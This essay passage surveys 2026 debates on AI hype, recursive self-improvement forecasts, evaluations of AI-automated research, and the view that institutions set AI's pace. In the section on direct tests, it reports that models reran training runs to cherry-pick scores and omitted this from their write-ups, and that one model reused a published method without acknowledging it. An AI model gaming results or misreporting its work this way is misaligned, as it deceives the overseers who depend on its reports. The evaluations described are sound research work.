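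Bareis interpreted the texts by coding their metaphors and stories, and did not measure what readers believed or bought as a result. Bareis notes that Meta's BlenderBot flopped in 2022 after giving wrong answers, and that ChatGPT, released a few months later, had the same problems with invented facts and bias. OpenAI may have framed its product better, but the study doesn't rule out that part of the excitement came from people finding ChatGPT more useful. Bareis also assumes from the outset that chatbots understand nothing, so the study isn't independent evidence for that claim.

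Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, most clearly separates the complaint about interests from the other two. Green argues that hype is a problem because it entrenches the industry, not because it misdescribes the technology. Entrenchment here means the concentration of power and resources in AI companies, the rapid spread of AI across sectors, and the public's lack of control over its direction. Teaching people how the models work would therefore not solve the problem, and Green recommends organised opposition instead. This objection would still hold, and might even be stronger, if every advertised ability were real.

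A company's interest in a claim does not prove the claim false. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender says companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she attributes the companies' warnings about their own products to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Frightening products do sound powerful, and the companies know it. But the models do find serious security flaws in widely used software, and a warning about that can be both good publicity and true. Motives are a reason to ask for better evidence, and that applies to some degree to everyone in this debate, including critics who sell books and newsletters.

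### Do sceptics keep changing their criteria?

Supporters of AI often complain that whatever a machine does, sceptics decide afterwards that it didn't count. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, an essay from about 2024, Bratton calls one family of responses "AI Denial". Some people in this family say AI can't be intelligent because it has no body. In Bratton's view, others call it unreal to oppose the corporations that make it, and a third group staked their reputations against deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and can't back down.

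Bratton illustrates the third group with the "Marcus Loop", a term from Agüera y Arcas. It is named after Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. In the loop, a critic first says something is impossible. When it happens, the critic says it doesn't really count, and then that it will fail any day now. When people adopt it anyway, the critic calls it bad for society, and never admits to having been wrong.

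Bratton concedes that denial has been useful, because relentless criticism of older, rule-based systems helped move the field towards deep learning. But the essay mostly attacks critics it does not name, which makes the charge hard to check. Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, argued in another essay that "AI denialism" would leave society unprepared. Bender objected in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that Rosenberg's essay also took on unnamed "pundits" and "influencers". A fair test needs a named person and dated statements, and Marcus published many such statements in 2026.

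Some of the criticism can look like a move from "it doesn't count" to "it's bad for society". *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026), published in September just after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, is mainly about harm to science. The concerns were whether OpenAI had benefited from other mathematicians' data, and whether researchers would keep trusting AI companies with unpublished work. However, Marcus was largely passing on these concerns from Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who had earlier been optimistic about people and machines working together. They can be justified however good the models are.

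In October OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no generality at all. Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, failure rate or training. Asking for that evidence was reasonable, and Marcus was not dismissing the system outright.

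The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, as saying that for three decades people had named this problem more often than any other as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody could say that enthusiasts had chosen the test after seeing the result. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035.

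Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons why it did not show general intelligence. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that Lean can check, and medicine and business have nothing comparable.

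Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, so he did not invent this reason for the occasion, even if it looks like the "doesn't really count" step. Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. He says that a true AGI would not have needed a human guide, but human mathematicians also work with colleagues and advisers, and nobody doubts their intelligence because of it. He also compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, as a feat of brute force that didn't carry over to much else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude was already writing software and answering questions on almost any subject.

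(Marcus called the proof inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is hardly elegant either.)

Marcus does sometimes admit mistakes. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) concedes that inflated company valuations lasted much longer than expected. But this concession is about investors, and he still calls the models unreliable and poor at following instructions in the same post.

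Whether a new objection is unfair depends on what the critic originally said. Someone who declares that no machine will ever prove a major theorem, and then dismisses theorems as unimportant once one does, has changed the standard. But "this system has general intelligence" covers nearly all cognitive tasks, so a critic can fairly answer each new version by pointing to something it still can't do. The list of failures should shrink as the models improve, and a critic who never reports that it has shrunk deserves suspicion.

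Enthusiasts also change their criteria. According to the notes for *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Sam Altman proclaimed in August that we are already in "the Singularity". That word usually refers to runaway machine progress that people can no longer follow or predict, and by that standard the announcement was premature.

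Marcus and Yudkowsky both link the mathematical successes to tasks whose results can be tested definitively. They disagree about how much of the world's work a computer can check, and whether that includes AI research. Marcus thinks most of medicine, business and robotics is excluded, so the successes will not extend far. Yudkowsky thinks the testable tasks include improving AI itself, so success there could soon spread to everything else.

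Writing predictions down in advance makes such disagreements easier to judge, but scoring them still takes judgment. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster scoring predictions made that January, including one that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After the summer's run of theorems, the forecaster considered that prediction plainly wrong, but on review found the case more ambiguous. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus scores his own confident predictions for 2025 and counts sixteen of seventeen as correct. The same post predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and any verdict on that will depend on whose definition of AGI is used.

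## The case that AI will transform economies within a few years

Most forecasts of rapid economic change depend on AI becoming very good at one particular job, which is AI research. The argument goes like this:

1. Once a model can do a worker's cognitive job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow.
2. Some of those copies can do research, including research on how to build better AI.
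3. Better AI does that research faster, so the next improvement comes sooner.
4. After enough rounds, AI outperforms human experts in most fields and speeds up medicine, engineering and the rest of the economy.

People in the field call steps 2 and 3 recursive self-improvement. The argument doesn't require today's models to be capable of most jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models learn poorly on the job.

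### Copies, chips and data

A company can train a frontier model once and then run copies with the same skills on more chips, whereas every new accountant has to learn accountancy from the beginning. The number of workers normally grows slowly, so an economy that keeps adding machines eventually has too few people to use them. If AI could do people's work, the supply of labour would grow as fast as companies could build data centres.

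This assumes that the model can do the whole job. If it does nine-tenths of an accountant's work and a person has to do the rest, each accountant can produce at most ten times as much. That would still be an enormous gain, but the number of accountants would limit total output.

Running copies of an AI researcher also takes chips, which AI companies already use to serve customers, test ideas and train the next model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could try to outbid others for more, but they would earn no customer revenue from the chips they used to run AI researchers.

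Training data is a less obvious constraint. In mathematics and programming, models can write their own practice problems and software can mark the answers, so developers with more chips can generate more training data. Business strategy has no comparable source of data, because results arrive years later and have many causes. People who expect rapid change therefore have to assume either that skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks like strategy, or that researchers will find ways for models to learn from much less feedback.

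The last step, from expert-level AI to a much richer economy, has received the least attention. Drugs still need trials, and institutions take time to change. A scenario in which output grows by 15% a year assumes that AI somehow shortens these delays.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that anyone who expects substantial automation of AI research soon has to believe, among other things, that much of this work is essentially software engineering.

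Software development has changed. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that most of the people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems, and often have them write the tests too.

But faster coding doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the clearest account of why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.) The account begins with a simple formula for how capable a model is:

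effective computing power = training computing power × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms or design that gets the same result from fewer chips. If overall progress becomes twice as fast while training computing power grows no faster than before, compute multipliers have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if they previously supplied between half and two-thirds of progress.

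Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement = √(research labour × experiment computing power)

With the same number of chips, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra finds the two figures surprisingly close but calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain, and people are not reliable judges of how much faster a tool has made them.

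A lot depends on the square root, which implies that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, though at a worsening rate. If research instead needs labour and experiments in a fixed ratio, ten times the labour on the same chips produces almost no extra progress. Economists call the first case substitution and the second a bottleneck, and there is little good data on which is closer to AI research.

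Even a large speed-up in AI research may not keep accelerating progress. Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the pace of research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and an infinite series of doublings fits into four years. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows despite the faster research. In the first case, progress would reach some physical limit, but possibly only after very large gains in capability.

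### The forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known early statement of this position. Amodei predicted that powerful AI, once it existed, would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century". This estimate already includes time for experiments on cells, animals and people, which even a very clever researcher can't speed up much.

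Amodei remains hopeful about AI's benefits but has become more worried about how fast it is advancing. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thought that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The essay also reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, describes AI as surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Amodei's forecast is therefore partly conditional, because it describes what AI companies could do if nobody slowed them down.

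Patel recently argued the other side of this debate, and earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

The run of mathematical results was a major reason. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that models prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that AI research needs those abilities even less. Mathematicians want proofs partly for the understanding they bring, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, and will use a method that nobody understands.

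Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because most of the ideas were already available. Persistent models that know every neighbouring field should be good at finding such combinations of existing ideas.

This is a good argument, but it overstates how similar AI research is to mathematics. Testing a training method costs more than checking a proof because it requires experiments. The results also vary slightly each time, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

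Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also gave dates in the autumn, reported in the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), respectively. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress.

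| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029; personally expects superintelligence in 2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
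| Erdil | The same event as Kokotajlo's | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasters are not all predicting the same thing, so they disagree less than their dates suggest, and Legg and Erdil could both be right. Legg's "minimal" AGI only has to do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Hassabis sets a higher standard, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

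Erdil's reasons go back to at least 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Besides extra horsepower, that revolution required agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities to change together, and they expected very smart AI to be one part of a similarly broad change. Still, a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is high. Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either figure is high enough for the world to need a plan.

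### Has the loop started?

The best evidence that AI has accelerated AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

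The doubling is an uncertain estimate. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. As Cotra notes, the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, which matter most for the feedback loop.

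Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. However, the faster pace had lasted only about a year, and diminishing returns may take longer to appear. Cotra's self-described "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

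Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company states in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

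Other company figures mostly measure how much researchers use AI. According to Patel, coding agent use among the top tenth of AI users on OpenAI's research staff rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, researchers would work only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would have to come mostly from help with work that people still lead.

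### Two direct tests

METR studied people working with AI. Two other groups gave agents whole research projects, and in both cases the agents failed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that comes close to the sort of research Patel has in mind. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would do as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

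On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15% of the gain. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. In mathematics, a proof checker would have rejected the equivalent trick, but here people had to find it by reading the logs. A lab that has to check every result this carefully loses much of the time that AI saves.

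The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human project that had already succeeded. Many capable researchers would also fail to invent something as good with the same budget. The comparison also covers only one invention.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

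The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper did better on originality, scoring 3 out of 4. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers had never passed their own AI review.

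These failures seem to come more from poor judgement than from a lack of knowledge or technical skill. The scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop, might have caused some of them. To test this, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped run the study, are also prominent advocates of the view that AI will change the economy slowly. But anonymous review would have had problems too. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers. And because the AI papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6, correcting for bias would change the verdict only if the bias were large.

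These failures are compatible with METR's finding. A researcher who knows which question to ask, and notices when an approach has failed, can get a lot of work from an agent that can do neither. This could easily double the pace of research. However, the need for human judgement would then limit further gains, and the fastest forecasts assume that AI will soon replace the people who supply it.

### Models released since the tests

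By December 2026 both tests were out of date in the way that matters most to Amodei and Patel, because models stronger than the ones tested (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5) had appeared, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI progress did speed up in the summer, a failure in July is weaker evidence about what AI could do in December than a five-month-old failure would have been a few years ago.

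Owen and Bye also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but both had probably seen the human paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. These runs don't show whether either model could have invented the method, but they suggest that both still had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

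Other evidence about the newest models is mixed. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February, models failed every task one of its researchers tried to hand over. By October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on a broader set of tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

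To test whether the newest models can invent a training method, researchers would have to ask them to rediscover one that humans found too recently for it to be in the models' training data. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run theirs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

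## The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly but to take decades to transform the economy. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute ranks AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal technology". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compares AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and explains that it is not normal in the way a hammer or a toothbrush is, although some readers of the essay had taken "normal" to mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI resembles a separate species, a superintelligence that acts on society from outside.

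The claim that "AI is normal technology" combines a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should control. Evidence for one part may not support the others. Slow adoption by firms, for example, would fit the prediction but wouldn't show that anyone could control a far more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor present the prediction as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

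### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The prediction depends on separating stages that people often run together. Slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference list four:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Reliability lags behind capability |
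| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Progress at one stage doesn't automatically speed up the next. If an AI company halves the time it needs to train a model, that doesn't shorten a hospital's purchasing process or settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

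Products lag behind methods because a model that can do something may not do it reliably. If a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step task without error only about 60% of the time. That success rate would look impressive in a demonstration but would be too low for running a payroll.

Adoption takes longer still, because people have to find out what a tool is good for. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Vinsel (2026) draws on decades of sociology to describe how this usually happens. A few enthusiasts show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. Vinsel finds the adoption of generative AI so far entirely normal, "and boring even".

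In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. But they also acknowledge that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. One product update largely removed this barrier, so slow-changing human habits do not explain every delay in adoption.

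Organisational and legal changes are the hardest to predict, because they often require people with different interests to act together. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is with factories, which had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity.

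Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that models have learned most of what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing, so people must first put them to work. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Mathematics and programming, where models can generate their own practice, are exceptions.

### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example of the gap between a method and a useful product is a tool that estimated hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the tool in 2018. It did well in the company's internal validation, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In use, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

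Researchers often score such tools by the probability that the tool rates a patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than a patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect tool would score 1. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found a score of 0.65.

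Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's definition was imprecise and of little use to doctors, though its analysis was not wrong. The tool also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the tool could score well by flagging cases they already knew about.

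Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

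This is good evidence that useful results can arrive long after a promising test, but poor evidence that caution slows adoption, because hundreds of hospitals installed the original tool before anyone outside Epic had shown that it worked. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them locally. The original was also a fairly simple statistical formula, very different from a frontier model, so the episode is mainly evidence about hospitals and their suppliers.

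### Drug trials and the position in November 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still call AI transformative and expect institutions to set the pace. They also say that institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They contrast this with two other views. The first, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The second is that existing professions and rules are fixed and technology will fit around them.

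The main example is medicine. Many people who expect superintelligence say it will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A common reply is that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cut the first stage to a week, the whole process would still take about eight years, only about a third less than before.

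Kapoor and colleagues agree with this reply but think people stop there too soon. They ask whether testing itself could be faster, for instance if computer simulations replaced some tests or governments redesigned their regulators. They therefore don't treat the eight years as fixed, and how fast AI improves health depends partly on reforms nobody has made yet.

Trials may also delay new drugs more than they reduce their number. Most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI picked better candidates, more would succeed even if every trial took as long as before, so the benefits would start late but could then be large. This is close to Amodei's forecast for medicine, which already allows some time for trials. The remaining disagreement is largely about how far trials can be shortened and how many can run at once.

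The position has become more conditional since 2025. The 2025 guide argued that self-improving AI would not change the argument much, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system. It conceded only in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that sort. In November, the new organisation listed measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues still doubt that self-improvement is close, mainly because models do much better on tasks with easily checked results than on open-ended ones.

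### The cost of checking

AI creates a further bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. Personal computers and the web made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could mostly rely on the results. A spreadsheet can carry a bad number through a whole budget, but it doesn't invent arithmetic. AI produces the work itself, such as a contract or a program, and it can be wrong in ways that look right. Someone who knows the subject has to check it. Frey calls this the "verification tax":

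net time saved = time saved on producing the work − time spent checking it

Say a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and AI can draft it in minutes. The lawyer saves about four hours if checking the draft takes six, but loses about two if it takes twelve.

Frey supports this with two studies. In customer support, where the work is standardised and easy to evaluate, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with much larger gains for novices. In a randomised trial, experienced software developers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's coding agents, but the contrast between work that is easy to check and work that isn't should last longer.

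Frey's legal example fits less well, because his argument is about checks that take a lot of work. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a bankruptcy filing full of fabricated citations, which opposing lawyers had spotted. Looking up whether a case exists takes minutes, and the firm had failed to do it. Law firms are also used to checking drafts, since partners have always reviewed the work of junior lawyers.

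Frey's longer-term worry is that if firms hire fewer of those junior lawyers because AI writes the first draft, fewer people will learn enough to check it. Frey proposes audit trails, records of where each claim came from, and clear standards for what counts as a proper check, and expects these institutional changes to take longer than new models do.

### What the extra output is for

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), Diane Coyle argues that growth comes from solving problems that people still have and care about. In her view, once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, it stops driving growth, however important it remains. She objects that most economic studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce with it, while few consider what the extra output would be for.

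Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to fall as machine thinking becomes cheap, as happened with earlier technologies. Lighting is the clearest case. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. People now use light without thinking about it, and electricity generation makes up only about 2% of the UK economy. Printing, which put monastic scribes out of work, makes up 0.5%. If AI follows the same path, spending would shift towards things that stay scarce, such as trust, human relationships and handmade goods.

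Something can have an enormous effect on the economy while making up a small share of it, as Coyle agrees. The argument implies that cheap thinking alone can't drive growth indefinitely, but it doesn't establish when the limit would be reached, and a rapid burst could come first. Book production in Europe, for example, went from perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year to millions of printed books within 50 years.

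The argument also depends on people continuing to want things that machines can't supply. The blogger oliviahelens mildly doubts this in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor. The blogger's reason is that television has largely replaced bards, and people may come to prefer a robot's version of other things too.

### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

The blogger oliviahelens mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from "the effects arrive gradually" that "AI is like earlier technologies". The blogger argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting a technology, and that AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still change human life far more. This is a fair point about AI's ultimate importance, but oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market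 will be unrecognisable in 2035.

A more direct threat to their forecast is that AI can help with its own adoption. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory to make better use of electricity, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and perhaps train the staff. The 2025 essay pointed out that social media companies still needed people to write large amounts of code around their recommendation models. A year later, oliviahelens replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had written about 90% of its own code. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the invention stage has sped up too.

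In a Substack note, Narayanan responds to Anthropic's figures for automated research by pointing to software companies. Many have now roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Many people had expected software output to grow enormously and engineers to become obsolete. Narayanan expects other cognitive jobs to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the hard-to-define work between those tasks.

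Radiology is Narayanan's other example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. But forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. According to Narayanan, the reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has found an ability at which radiologists still beat AI, which suggests that a job is more than a bundle of tasks.

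These examples show that automating tasks doesn't necessarily automate a whole job quickly, but they don't show that every bottleneck will last. AI can shorten delays that come from work, such as coding, paperwork or training. It can do much less to shorten the wait to see whether patients develop side effects, or the time a legislature takes to decide whether to trust a new kind of evidence. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of the delay in each industry is work, which neither side has measured.

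Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. He singles out a fully closed loop of self-improvement as the point where that control could break down, and suggests that governments regulate it. The forecast therefore depends partly on policy, since a company or government could remove the bottleneck by choosing to take people out of the loop for the sake of speed.

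### Who decides what counts as a bottleneck?

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to the position from the opposite side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that the word "normal" implies that technology always moves in one direction and that this direction is progress. People who accept this will think they have no choice but to adapt. Watters cites the historian David Noble, who held that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America, while engineers presented it as neutral progress.

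Some of this criticism attributes views to Narayanan and Kapoor that they don't hold. Watters describes a "normal" technology as a mundane one, but they have repeatedly denied meaning that. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own course. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI can develop in several directions, and that researchers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that help them. In his July keynote, Narayanan also warned AI researchers against simply accepting that AI will do much of their work.

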